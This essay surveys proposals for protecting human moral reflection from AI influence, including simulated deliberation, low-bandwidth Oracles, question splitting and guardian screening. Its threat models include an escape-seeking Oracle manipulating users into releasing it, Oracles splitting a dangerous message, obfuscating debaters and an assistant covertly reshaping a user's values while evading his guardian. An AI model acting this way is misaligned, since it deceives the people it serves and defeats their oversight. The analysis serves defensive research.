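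A defender answered that nobody had a promising way to carry out those steps, and that an AI could make educated guesses about a simulated person without simulating one. The worm comparison also leaves out what makes the human case difficult, which is that people argue about which of their impulses they ought to keep. They would have to interpret the instruction "Improve the procedure by its own standards", and they disagree about the standards, though Christiano's construction at least makes somebody responsible for dealing with that disagreement.

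### Moving the deliberation into the real world

Christiano later looked for ways to use less extreme thinkers. One was HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with help from further copies of the same arrangement. Each copy can then think briefly, so no one has to stay sane through a million years of deliberation. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* preserves text in which Christiano called HCH his best precise model of "a human's enlightened judgment", and also "pretty problematic".

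By 2021 Christiano had largely given up on using hypothetical people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, is about how to make AI honestly reveal what it knows. An appendix sketches how honest answers could define a goal. The schoolteacher judges only what happens to her by tomorrow, because she cannot judge the far future. The AI describes many possible tomorrows, and she picks the future self she would most trust to take over from her. She will probably pick a self who has eaten over one who has missed a meal. That self picks a successor in the same way, with the AI predicting the choice, and so on down a very long chain. Anyone in the chain may choose another person, or a machine, instead of a future self. The last person in the chain judges what the AI should do now.

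Like the systems that serve Alice and Bob, the AI has to keep these people safe and gather influence for them to direct later. It does not need to predict what they will finally value. The report assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, that they will accept AI systems that mostly wait for instructions, and that the reasoning of the people in the chain about their situation is at least as good as the report's.

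Christiano gave two main reasons for changing the design. He was not sure that an AI capable of gaining power could reason about the abstract 2012 definition. The new version requires only easy predictions about people and predictions that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway. He also worried that people in a setting so unlike real life might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. Ideally, nobody in the new chain would ever realize that they existed only to define an AI's goal.

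The change removes much of the insulation. The 2012 schoolteacher thinks inside a sealed calculation, while her 2021 counterpart lives among AI systems, including her own, and any of them might try to change her mind. The report admits that the honest answers it hopes to obtain would not expose subtle manipulation. She could learn from them whether she is physically safe, but she could not use them to distinguish random noise from a clever plan she doesn't understand.

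The proposed defence against manipulation relies on manipulative influences being rare unless somebody searches for them. Suppose a person sees a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips, and five years later she decides to spend her life making them. When she looks back, she can find nothing wrong with how she reached that decision. But beforehand she would not have cared which of, say, 1,000 advertisements she saw, and if she had seen any of the other 999, she would have thought the paperclip plan a bad one. The AI can therefore discount the odd result without knowing how the advertisement worked.

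The same reasoning can lead the AI to discard a good result. In another of the report's examples, people slowly lose their minds in any atmosphere but the one they evolved in. If the AI averages over many atmospheres, madness looks like the normal outcome of deliberation. The report responds by presuming in favour of conditions close to those people are adapted to. This resolves the atmosphere example but helps less with deciding which arguments people should encounter. If only one pamphlet in 1,000 would have led a slaveholder to see that slavery was wrong, averaging would discount the pamphlet along with the advertisement.

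Small mistakes could also add up along the chain. The report accepts this because ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's choices today shape who they will be tomorrow. An earlier sketch of Christiano's shows how small the mistakes would have to be. Each hour, the person states what fraction of her values she lost by becoming who she now is. The AI's score multiplies together everything that survived, and then multiplies by V, the final verdict on how well things went:

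Score = (1 − l₁)(1 − l₂) … (1 − lₙ) × V

Because of the multiplication, later successes cannot make up for one disastrous hour, such as one when somebody kills her and puts a robot accomplice in her place. Multiplication also penalizes long deliberation. If she loses one part in a million every hour, about 92% remains after ten years, but less than 0.02% after a thousand. Christiano expected most of the losses to be exceptionally small, and saw many problems with combining them this way.

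### What could go wrong inside

Several readers of *Formalizing value extrapolation* doubted that the simulated person would stay sane. One imagined a kidnapper who locks someone in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill, or resentful enough to give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the simulated person could use her unlimited computer to make a pleasant life with good company. This deals with boredom and loneliness, but it creates new temptations. With control over everything around her, she might begin with an attractive companion and end up doing nothing but enjoying herself. She would also have to keep her own values from drifting while she built a society whose values would not drift either, which one reader thought far too hard for a single person.

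Christiano himself noted that anyone who finds an infinitely powerful computer on her desk will realize that she is hypothetical, and he suspected that this would change his own view of how much hypothetical people matter. One reader added that if human values turn out to be largely selfish, the simulated people may tell the AI to serve them and ignore everyone alive. The simulated people may also have real interests. *Nonperson Predicates* raises the possibility that an AI which models a human as accurately as it can will create a sentient being. If so, and if the AI estimated the outcome of the deliberation in enough detail, the estimate itself could cause suffering.

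Defenders can answer nearly all of these objections by saying that the people in the simulation will be wiser than we are, and that they can foresee such failures, seal off part of their simulated world and study it from outside. One critic replied that these people might notice a problem only after they had altered themselves, and that living people understand the pressures on themselves better than the pressures on their simulated descendants.

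The AI may also influence the people who define its goal. Its goal is a high score, so it benefits if they adopt a standard that is easy to meet. The obvious precaution is to give the simulated schoolteacher no input from the AI and keep her from running a copy of it, but she and her colleagues have to study the AI at some point to score it. If they can predict its actions, it can choose those actions to influence what they see. Christiano expected them to let the AI influence them once they were powerful enough, since that is how they would control it. They would have to judge for themselves when this was safe, as an administrator would.

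Another objection is that small differences at the start may lead to very different conclusions. The schoolteacher's first decisions about her surroundings will affect all her later ones. In the discussion of Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), one commenter asked whether a person should begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, since whatever she reads first changes how she takes in the rest. The commenter expected slight variants of the same process to disagree vehemently. The AI could consider many variants and act only where they agree, an approach similar to Yudkowsky's proposal. That would protect against accidents of reading order, but not against the schoolteacher's blind spots, which all the variants would share.

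Dai objects that the phrase "long reflection" suggests people mainly lack time. He lists flaws that more time may not fix: people are bad at philosophy and do not realize it, they compete for status while believing they are pursuing morality, and they fall for plausible philosophical arguments even when nobody is trying to deceive them. He wants humanity to spend a long period correcting these flaws before it builds extremely powerful technology, though he does not promise that this will succeed. Toby Ord replied that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing, but he and Dai still seem to disagree about the order. Ord's book made safety from existential catastrophe a precondition for the long reflection. Dai thinks humanity cannot secure that safety until most of the correction is done, because people who still have these flaws might make an irreversible mistake or end the process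 early out of overconfidence.

Dai's main reason for hope is that humans have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long period, so it makes sense to preserve the conditions in which they did. This counts against the 2012 construction, which places a person alone with an infinite computer, more than against the later one, because people made that progress in large societies where they could point out each other's mistakes.

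### Whether an ideal adviser has any authority

Philosophers were debating hypothetical deliberators before anyone proposed using them in AI. Full-information theories of value hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. Peter Railton defended a version in which the informed self acts as an adviser, and a person's good is what this adviser would want her actual, uninformed self to want. For example, a schoolteacher who knew everything about farming would not want to read a book about it, but she would want her actual self to read one.

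David Sobel questioned whether a single mind could hold the information that such an adviser needs. To compare two lives fairly, she would have to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what it is like to be a contented dairy farmer may be never having felt the horror that an animal campaigner feels in a barn, so an adviser who had felt that horror could not fully know the farmer's life. Connie Rosati argued that someone who had absorbed all those lives might be so different from the schoolteacher that the schoolteacher would have no reason to defer to her. An unlimited computer would make this problem worse, because it would let the simulated self change much more than any real person has.

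David Enoch asked why anyone should idealize people's desires. People trust a careful measurement of a room over a guess because the room has a length, and care brings them closer to it. If moral facts are similarly independent of what people think, long reflection is a way of finding them, and it can fail. But if values are only what people would want after reflection, there is no independent fact for reflection to approach, and defenders of this view need some other reason to prefer what people would want after reflection to what they want now.

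Commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* had much the same dispute. One compared reflection to factoring a 2048-bit number. A person might use the best available methods for a century, find the factors 2 and 7, and still be wrong about the rest. Another replied that a number's factors don't depend on the method used to find them, but that on some views of ethics, a person's values are defined as the outcome of a process she endorses.

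Somebody has to choose the process by which a simulated deliberation defines a person's values. Joe Carlsmith doubts that any one way of idealizing a person is privileged over the others. Many look reasonable, they may lead to different conclusions, and at some point the person has to decide which of them to accept as her own. In Christiano's construction, the programmers make much of that decision when they choose whom to record, on which day, and what to put in the simulated room. The simulation keeps outsiders away from the deliberation, but the programmers still control how it begins.

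These criticisms apply most strongly to the claim that long deliberation defines what is valuable. Christiano needs only the weaker claim that a goal defined this way is safer to give an AI than the alternatives. The 2021 report makes a similar point about its own chain of future selves. These selves can build any tools we could have built and grow over many generations, so if they cannot work out what to do, there is little hope that anyone can.

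### Letting AI systems do the reflecting

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger writing as a visiting scholar at Forethought, rejects that last step in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). The blogger argues that people should eventually pass most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that study moral arguments and change their values in response. Such systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

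The handover would happen only once there was strong evidence that the systems were not scheming and they had proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. They would also need to be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values but stable enough to do so only for good reasons, and far more intelligent than people before making most decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the future would have less than 1% of its potential value if humans stayed in control. The estimate assumes that a world following a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of one following the correct theory, and that a world people run much as they do now would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. The percentages are guesses, but one of the reasons behind them is harder to dismiss: people seldom consult moral philosophers today, and might ignore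 an AI that told them an unwelcome moral truth. So even if a protected environment helped people reach better conclusions, they might not act on them.

The proposal assumes that people can recognize an AI that is good at moral philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing for this by surveying professional philosophers and building benchmarks. If Dai is right that people are bad at philosophy and do not notice, neither test would be reliable, because people would grade the answers. A commenter in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* wants people to decide when and how AI enters moral deliberation, and says they have never seen a plan for AI to replace that deliberation "that didn't seem really bad to me".

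The plan also depends on whether there are moral truths. If there are, the AI systems are supposed to look for them directly. If there are none, Bentham's Bulldog wants the systems to act like a parliament in which each moral theory holds seats in proportion to the share of humans who would accept it after ideal reflection. To allocate the seats, the systems would have to predict what people would conclude after a deliberation that never happened, which raises the same problems as Christiano's construction.

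## Limiting how much information reaches people

People deliberating in the real world sometimes need to hear from outsiders, and a low-bandwidth channel lets them do so at less risk. A bit is a choice between two possibilities, so a persuader who can send b bits has only 2ᵇ messages to choose from. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 combinations. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per character, since readers can guess most letters from the ones before. At that rate, 500 words of English, or about 3,000 characters, carry roughly 3,000 bits, and the number of possible messages has more than 900 digits.

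Adversarial optimization is a search, so it does worse when there are fewer messages to search. Suppose that one message in a billion would manipulate the schoolteacher into changing her values. If someone picks 1,024 messages without regard to their effect on her, the chance that the list contains a harmful one is at most about one in a million. More generally, a persuader who can send b bits can choose from a list of 2ᵇ messages. If a fraction p of all messages is harmful, the chance that the list contains one is at most 2ᵇ × p. Each extra bit doubles this limit. In this example it exceeds 1 at 30 bits, so it no longer rules anything out. At 3,000 bits, the persuader almost certainly has many harmful messages to choose from.

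A short list also helps the administrator, who could read all 1,024 messages beforehand in under nine hours at thirty seconds each. But the small number of messages is no reassurance if the persuader writes them.

### What a few bits can still do

Limiting the number of bits doesn't limit what each message can mean. If the schoolteacher has agreed that "yes" means she should open a sealed envelope containing a 500-word appeal, one bit is enough to deliver the appeal. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) therefore restricts the answers themselves. It assumes that an Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, is extremely intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible answer that would manipulate its users into releasing it. The paper's low-bandwidth Oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its users know or strongly suspect to be safe. In the extreme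 case, the list contains just "yes" and "no".

Even then, they advise against questions whose answers can be self-fulfilling, such as which share price will rise. Moral discussions have the same problem. If an AI answers "yes" when asked whether a group will end up favouring some reform, members who like to be on the winning side may support it and so make the prediction come true.

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example also needs only one bit, since his best design produces only two reports, incriminating or not. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) studies senders who have a limited number of messages, and finds that the limit stops mattering once there are as many messages as the listener has possible actions. On a yes-or-no decision, a prosecutor who controls the investigation can therefore do as well with one bit as with a 500-page report. The listener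 in these models reasons perfectly and cannot be swayed by wording. Real people can be, and a narrow channel protects them from clever wording, but it does little about a sender who decides what to investigate.

When the listener has more options, a limit on messages weakens the sender but can also hurt the listener. In a case that matches one of Aybas and Turkel's numerical examples, eight charities are equally likely to be the best, the schoolteacher gives only when she is almost certain which one is, and a fundraiser profits from a gift to any of them. With eight messages, he can name the best charity every time, and she always gives. With two, he can tell her when one particular charity is the best and otherwise leave her unsure, so she gives about one time in eight. The limit prevents about seven-eighths of the gifts, which she would have wanted to make and he would have profited from.

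Bits also add up over repeated exchanges. Suppose users are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two Oracles for five bits each. Each Oracle's 32 possible messages are safe alone, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and each Oracle could send half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying the first half of the answer before asking for the second. This works for questions about things like share prices, but there is usually no way to verify half of a moral conclusion.

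A persuader who hears replies can also adapt to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared AI conversations with a single 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with another. But the conversations averaged seven turns, so participants probably read more words, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of adaptation.

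### A narrower channel in an experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closest to testing a limit on how much information AI can send people. In their experiments on British policy, AI normally wrote 294 words per message, replied in under a second and moved opinion by about 13.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they limited it to about 55 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply, its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with elite debaters who had practised against it.

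At Shannon's rate, the AI's side of an average conversation shrank from about 11,000 bits to about 2,000. Cutting four-fifths of the information removed only about 30% of the effect. The researchers changed length and speed together, so either could be responsible, though they suspect that the number of factual claims matters most. Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points. A persuader with 2,000 bits can still choose from far more messages than anyone could check, so the experiment provides little evidence about channels of ten or twenty bits.

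*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found a similar pattern when AI models tried to persuade one another. Longer messages were generally more persuasive, but the extra length sometimes added irrelevant material that could weaken the argument.

### Dividing a question so that nobody sees an attack

Few moral questions can be stated in ten bits. In 2016, Christiano described security amplification, in which a group could answer a large question without any member seeing much of it. He meant it to protect the people who train AI, because an AI that learns from their judgments would also learn their weaknesses. He calls an input an attack if it makes a person stop cooperating honestly. Dividing an attack among ten similar people might help, but showing all of it to each of them doesn't, since an argument that corrupts one will probably corrupt all ten.

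The plan needs a measure of how complex a question is. Let μ(Q) be the probability that a person inventing questions at random would come up with question Q. Its complexity is then

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

A question with one chance in 1,024 of coming up has a complexity of 10 bits. The condition for safety is that the simplest successful attack on one person is more complex than the simplest pieces the group needs:

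k(simplest pieces needed) < k(simplest attack on one person)

If this holds, the group can keep dividing a question until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. An attacker then has to find an attack that still works after the question is divided, which should be harder, and building groups out of groups should make it harder still.

Christiano expected the pieces of a question to be simpler than the question itself because the same small question arises in many large ones. "When did this happen?" comes up in asking what caused the Great Depression and in asking what the Spanish flu led to. If every question splits into 16 pieces, each piece must drop about five bits of information about the original to count as simpler. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition of complexity and hoped someone would find a better one.

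He also guessed how large the pieces could be. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million such questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed AI researcher, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Those numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. By his estimate, ten people could test two million questions a year. At that rate, testing 100 million would take ten people 50 years or 500 people one year, and testing 10³⁰ would be impossible.

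It is harder to divide a bad argument among members than a bad phrase. Christiano suggested that members could ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], where the brackets stand for material that other members hold, and then review the list of steps. An attacker might still find an argument that convinces people at every level of review. Christiano could not think of a plausible example, and was not sure such an argument would be bad. He later added that this procedure could not work on its own, though he still thought the general approach plausible.

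### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight

William Saunders, an alignment researcher, pointed out that people who found Christiano's larger plan for training AI plausible often had a different version in mind. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person receives a request in ordinary language, has 15 minutes to a day to study it, and can hand parts of it to others. In low-bandwidth oversight, a person sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else along unread. Saunders calculated that Christiano's two numbers allow inputs of about 10 and 38 words of typical English. Shannon's rate gives about 4 and 17.

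High-bandwidth oversight keeps people's common sense, but one person who falls for a bad argument can pass it on to the rest. Low-bandwidth oversight reduces that risk, but Saunders pointed out that because the set of inputs is finite, someone could replace each person with a table of their responses to every input. So anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookup tables could do moral philosophy should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could. People would have to work out explicitly how to reason about such questions before they began, and realizing this made Saunders more nervous about the plan.

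### One moral question in pieces

Suppose the schoolteacher joins a citizens' panel that must advise on whether an artificial companion, a new kind of mind, should be legally protected from deletion. The companion has submitted a 20,000-word petition. The panel suspects that the companion searched for whatever would move them, so no member reads all of it.

One member divides the question into whether the mind can be harmed, how much protection would burden other people, and whether courts could enforce it. A second member considers harm by asking whether the mind avoids damage, whether it reports distress, and whether its makers trained it to do so. The schoolteacher receives single sentences and says whether each one reports distress. Members pass the answers back up, and the first member eventually reads "harm unlikely, burden low, enforceable" and advises against protection.

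One page of the petition describes how the mind still prepares every evening for a conversation with an owner who died in the spring. The schoolteacher judges each sentence separately and answers "no" every time, because none of them reports distress. If she had read the whole page, she might have recognized grief or a sales technique. The panel also never learns that the company runs the mind as 40,000 copies, because nobody asked whether it was one mind or many. And the members have little opportunity to rethink what counts as harm, because they are given a fixed definition of the word.

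The research group Ought (2020) found similar losses in an experiment that Saunders helped run, using 49 film reviews by Roger Ebert. Experts made a true or false claim about each review and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. Other experts added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and never the whole review. With settings chosen afterward to keep false acceptances low, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. Under some other settings, it did little better than chance.

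The mistakes resemble the panel's. One reviewer called immature adults "kids" and "brats", and a judge could take them for high-school students because the evidence against that reading was scattered through the review. In another review, a paragraph praised a film, though no single sentence did. Dividing the material may work better for other tasks. In the 2026 study *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an AI model split questions into about nine parts and sent a fifth of the parts to people. This helped when people could look up each part separately, which they can seldom do with moral questions.

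Ought's experiments tested whether a group can judge accurately when each member sees only part of the material. Nobody appears to have tested the main claim of security amplification, that an attack which works on one person fails on such a group. Researchers could start with messages known to persuade people for bad reasons, and compare readers who see a whole message with groups whose members each see part of it.

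In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to Christiano, Dai gave a general reason to expect losses. People can use much of what they know only when they see the whole task. A translator who sees one word at a time cannot translate the sentence well, and someone who sees a fragment of a request may take it too literally without noticing. Showing people larger pieces would let them use more of their knowledge but might also corrupt them. Christiano accepted that the group would lose abilities and proposed that it learn to use outside sources, such as dictionaries and human experts. Dai answered that consulting outside people raises the same choice between small and large pieces. His objection seems even stronger for moral judgment than for translation, because the panel has no equivalent of a dictionary to consult.

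### Reassembly, framing and speed

Harmless pieces can still combine into something harmful. Christiano gives the example of a group that asks what a user wants and then asks which action best serves those wants. Each question is harmless, but together they can produce a plan that pursues only a rough and partly mistaken summary of the user's values. The panel could do the same by summarizing what citizens care about and then choosing whichever law scores highest on the summary.

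Whoever divides the question into parts may also be dishonest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) studies debates between two AI systems in front of a human judge. In an earlier form of debate, a dishonest system could divide an easy question into parts so hard that its opponent could detect that there was a mistake but not find it. Such arguments had already appeared, unplanned, in earlier experiments.

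In their new version, a prover divides the claim into parts and an estimator gives each part a probability. The prover must then point to a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither system can find a mistake, the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover without much more computing power. However, the procedure rejects correct arguments whose conclusions depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their parts. They regard rejection as the safe error, but it may not be safe for the citizens' panel, because rejecting a sound argument for protecting the new mind leaves that mind open to deletion.

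Someone who frames the questions honestly still influences the answer. "Would protection raise prices?" and "Would you delete it while it asked you not to?" each take a one-bit reply, but they push the panel toward different conclusions. Counting the bits in the replies does not measure this influence, which is part of an administrator's wider control over the agenda.

Narrow channels are also slow. At ten words per piece, the petition becomes 2,000 pieces. Looking at each for thirty seconds takes about 17 hours, while reading the petition straight through takes about 80 minutes. Checking every pair of pieces for contradictions would add another two million questions, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. AI systems could answer them faster, but the panel would then have to trust those systems. One alignment researcher told Dai that low-bandwidth oversight seemed unlikely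 to be competitive with other ways of training AI. A panel has less reason to hurry if loyal AI systems protect its members' interests while they think, as in Christiano's example of Alice and Bob.

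## Screening messages and choosing who may take part

The citizens' panel divided the petition because it had nobody it trusted to read the whole text. An AI guardian as capable as the companion could have read the petition first and explained to the panel how each page was meant to influence its members. Christiano defended this kind of screening in a written exchange with Dai, who had asked how people could avoid adversarial messages without retreating into a bubble of trusted people and AI systems.

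In the future Christiano describes, people ignore most messages from strangers, as they already do with email. AI systems read the rest and report the intended effect of each message before anyone decides whether to open it. Senders pay a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so attacks cost them something even if only a few are caught. Christiano compares the situation to computer security, where some people are much more careful than others. He thinks the problem may be too hard for civilization to handle, but sees no reason it should be especially hard in principle.

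Christiano mainly argues that an attacker who picks a message for its effect on a reader must be able to predict that effect, and that a guardian of equal ability can make the same prediction. If the message would lead the reader to a false conclusion, the guardian can point out the error. If it threatens the reader, the guardian can help them keep to whatever policy they have on threats. The attacker can still choose where to strike, while the guardian has to defend everywhere, but Christiano expects deposits and liability to offset some of that advantage.

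### What an equally capable guardian can guarantee

Christiano's argument involves three judgments:

- X is the judgment the schoolteacher would reach through idealized deliberation.
- X′ is the judgment she actually reaches.
- X″ is the guardian's estimate of X after it learns X′.

The guardian acts on X″. Christiano claims that if the guardian knows everything the attacker knows, no message can shift X″ in a direction the attacker can predict.

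Suppose the question is whether she should give her inheritance to the animal charity, and X is the answer idealized deliberation would reach. The guardian and the charity's AI system both start with a 50% probability that X is yes. Left alone, she reaches the same answer as idealized deliberation 80% of the time, so a yes from her raises the guardian's probability that X is yes to 80%, and a no lowers it to 20%. The charity's system then finds a message that makes her say yes 95% of the time when X is yes and 60% of the time when X is no. In 200 such cases, with X evenly split, she now says yes 95 + 60 = 155 times instead of 100.

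| In 200 cases | She says yes | X″ after a yes | X″ after a no | Average X″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 100 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Message, guardian unaware of it | 155 | 80% | 20% | 66.5% |
| Message, guardian knows its effect | 155 | 61% | 11% | 50% |

An unaware guardian gives every yes the same weight as before, so its average estimate rises, as the charity could have predicted. An informed guardian knows that only 95 of the 155 yeses match X, so it gives a yes less weight. It gives a no more weight, because she said it despite the message. Together, these two changes exactly cancel the rise in the average estimate.

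They cancel whatever the numbers are. If I is the information that the guardian and the attacker share, M is the message, and a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, then

E[X″ | I, M] = E[ E[X | X′, I, M] | I, M ] = E[X | I, M] = E[X | I]

The second equality is the general rule of probability that a reasoner's current estimate equals the average estimate it expects to have after seeing some evidence. The last equality requires the guardian to know what the attacker knows, since otherwise the attacker's decision to send M could reveal something about X. For example, if the charity privately knew that X was no, it could expect the message to raise the guardian's estimate from 32% to 41% on average, unless the guardian treated the decision to send it as a bad sign.

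This result protects only the guardian's estimate. The schoolteacher still says yes 55 more times than she would have without the message. The guardian also loses information. Its best guess at X is right in 135 cases with the message, compared with 160 without it. So an attacker who cannot steer the guardian can still make the schoolteacher's judgment less useful to it. Christiano notes that the guardian can foresee this too, which gives it a reason to block the message or attach a warning. In a protected environment, that decision matters more than the guarantee about X″, because the participants are supposed to do the thinking themselves.

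### An attack that looks like a conversation

Dai asked Christiano to imagine an attacker who tells an AI assistant to befriend him and discuss philosophy with him, for years if necessary, until he adopts some moral theory and starts spreading it. The assistant also tries not to alert his guardian. The assistant's argument may contain a mistake that neither Christiano nor his guardian can find, because nobody knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions.

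Dai suggested that a guardian might instead predict what an uncorrupted person would say and treat departures from that as suspicious. But honest people also depart from such predictions when they change their minds. Suppose the schoolteacher's oldest friend decides after months of thought that insects matter morally. Her own AI warns her that if she says so, the schoolteacher's guardian will flag her as possibly manipulated by an attacker and may block her in future, so she talks about something else. If this happened everywhere, Dai argued, moral progress would depend more on what filters predicted people would say than on what people thought.

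Dai also thought that such a failure could become permanent. People would need to work together to improve the guardians' models, but a guardian could not distinguish an honest proposal for improvement from an attempt to weaken its defences. The friend's silence also leaves no record, whereas a filter that blocks unfamiliar moral arguments at least leaves a record of what it blocked.

Christiano answered that he would rather have the guardian examine a message's effects than guess whether its sender is corrupted, though he agreed that in Dai's case the two methods would look much alike. He imagined an attacker who drafts several remarks that a person might naturally make, and always sends the one that pushes hardest toward the desired conclusion. Each remark is innocent alone, but together they push the reader toward that conclusion. An equally capable guardian would see which way each remark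 pushes, and after a few of them would notice that the reader's errors were all in the same direction.

He then conceded an important weakness in the guardian, which has no access to the remarks that the attacker discarded. It can compare how hard two remarks push, but it cannot determine whether a remark pushes harder than an honest speaker's would have, or whether sound reasoning leads that way.

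Suppose an honest speaker with no special knowledge is as likely to make a remark for a conclusion as against it. An attacker who drafts four such remarks and sends the most favourable will send a favourable one 15 times out of 16. The honest speaker would make ten favourable remarks in a row about once in a thousand conversations, and the attacker would do so about half the time, so after such a run the guardian could be fairly confident that something was wrong. But a farm vet who has good reasons for the conclusion might make favourable remarks 90% of the time. She would then make ten in a row about 35% of the time, and the guardian could hardly distinguish her from the attacker.

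Christiano thought this problem arises only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but the reader and her guardian don't, or when the guardian has to defer to a discussion among several people. Those cases include much of moral reflection. For example, the schoolteacher has never worked in a slaughterhouse or kept pigs, so she needs to hear from people who have.

He also expected people to postpone most of their moral deliberation until the most dangerous period of AI development was over. In the meantime, they could tell their AI systems not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and to rely on carefully chosen sources. He worried that people would instead keep arguing on the internet and instruct their AI systems not to interfere. Even those who followed his advice would need to decide how to choose their sources.

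### Whose advice people follow

Participants might help with vetting by giving less weight to advisers they distrust. For *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three online studies in the United Kingdom to test whether people do this.

The first study had 189 participants and six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his uncle an old laptop for $200, then finds he could sell it online for $300. Participants read four sentences recommending either the selfish or the generous choice, then marked on a 100-point scale what he should do. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher named Frederick Shields. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable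 than the AI, by 57.6 to 51.1 out of 100, but the advice attributed to him didn't influence their answers detectably more.

In the second study, 490 people first tried an AI called AdviceAI, which the researchers had set up to be either helpful or useless. One participant asked the useless version how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, and it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the helpful version's at 38. Both versions then gave the same advice on a dilemma the participants had already judged. Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, counting movement in either direction, and AdviceAI's earlier performance made no detectable difference.

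In the third study, 663 people received only selfish advice. One group read plausible reasons for it, and another read a bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma. Together, these two groups moved about 8 points toward the selfish choice. There was no significant difference between them, but people who read the reasons were more likely to report rethinking their answers. A third group read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price. That group moved about 7 points away from the selfish choice, which the researchers had not predicted.

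Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. They regard this as a poor way to take moral advice, because people who defer don't develop their own understanding. The studies used small dilemmas and a single piece of advice, with no follow-up, so people may behave differently when deciding what to do with an inheritance. The results are still a problem for an administrator who admits a doubtful adviser and tells participants to be careful, because the people in the studies distrusted AdviceAI and its advice still changed their answers. Even if advisers are carefully vetted, people may simply adopt their conclusions.

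### Trusted participants or guaranteed opponents

One way to choose participants is to admit only people and AI systems with a record of honesty. This keeps out the most obvious attackers, but whoever judges the record may mistake agreement for good sense, and the people admitted may share blind spots. The schoolteacher's environment might admit a vet, a philosopher and a well-tested AI and still lack anyone who thinks that farming animals is a good way of life.

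Another way is to guarantee a place for opposing advocates, whether or not anyone trusts them. The political theorist Bernard Manin defends this approach for political debate in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* (2017). He starts from the rule that a judge must hear both parties before deciding. Ancient Athens applied a similar rule to lawmaking by electing five citizens to defend an existing law when someone proposed replacing it.

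Manin argues that free speech and a diverse group are not enough to produce real opposition. People hold back criticism because they want others to like them, and groups spend most of their time discussing what every member already knows. He imagines a diverse assembly whose members all fear the same danger and are considering stronger police powers. Because their backgrounds differ, they will probably give many different reasons for the measure, but few against it. Mill praised the Catholic Church for patiently listening to a "devil's advocate" before declaring anyone a saint. Manin points out that the Church required the objections, so it heard them even when nobody would have volunteered any.

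Guaranteed opposition also helps with the weakness Christiano conceded. A guardian cannot see what an advocate chose to leave out, but an opponent has a reason to find it. When the meat producers' association quotes one reassuring inspection report, the charity can produce the other thirty-nine. The guardian doesn't need to decide which side is right or whether either is sincere. Opposition works less well for philosophical arguments, because there is no public record of the arguments an advocate tried and discarded.

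Hearing from advisers who disagree may also reduce deference. Someone who accepts any advice that seems good enough cannot follow both advisers, so she may have to weigh their reasons. Each participant in the studies by Landes and colleagues had only one adviser, so the results don't show whether this would happen.

The approach has drawbacks. Two advocates may both search for whatever moves the audience, and the one with the better AI may win. Earlier results on communication games also show that adding a source can make the others reveal less. Nor does hearing both sides guarantee an open mind. Manin cites a classic experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same documents, and each group became more confident in its original view. He concludes that organizers must actively draw people's attention to arguments against their existing beliefs.

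Someone also has to decide which views count as opposing. Until 1987, the fairness doctrine required American broadcasters to present opposing views on controversial public questions. According to Manin, regulators never managed to settle what made one view the opposite of another, and stations avoided controversial subjects for fear of lawsuits. Manin admits that debates for and against a proposal leave out other possibilities, but he values their simplicity because it lets ordinary citizens follow the choice. This defence suits a vote on a bill better than it suits moral reflection, where the best answer may be one that neither side has proposed.

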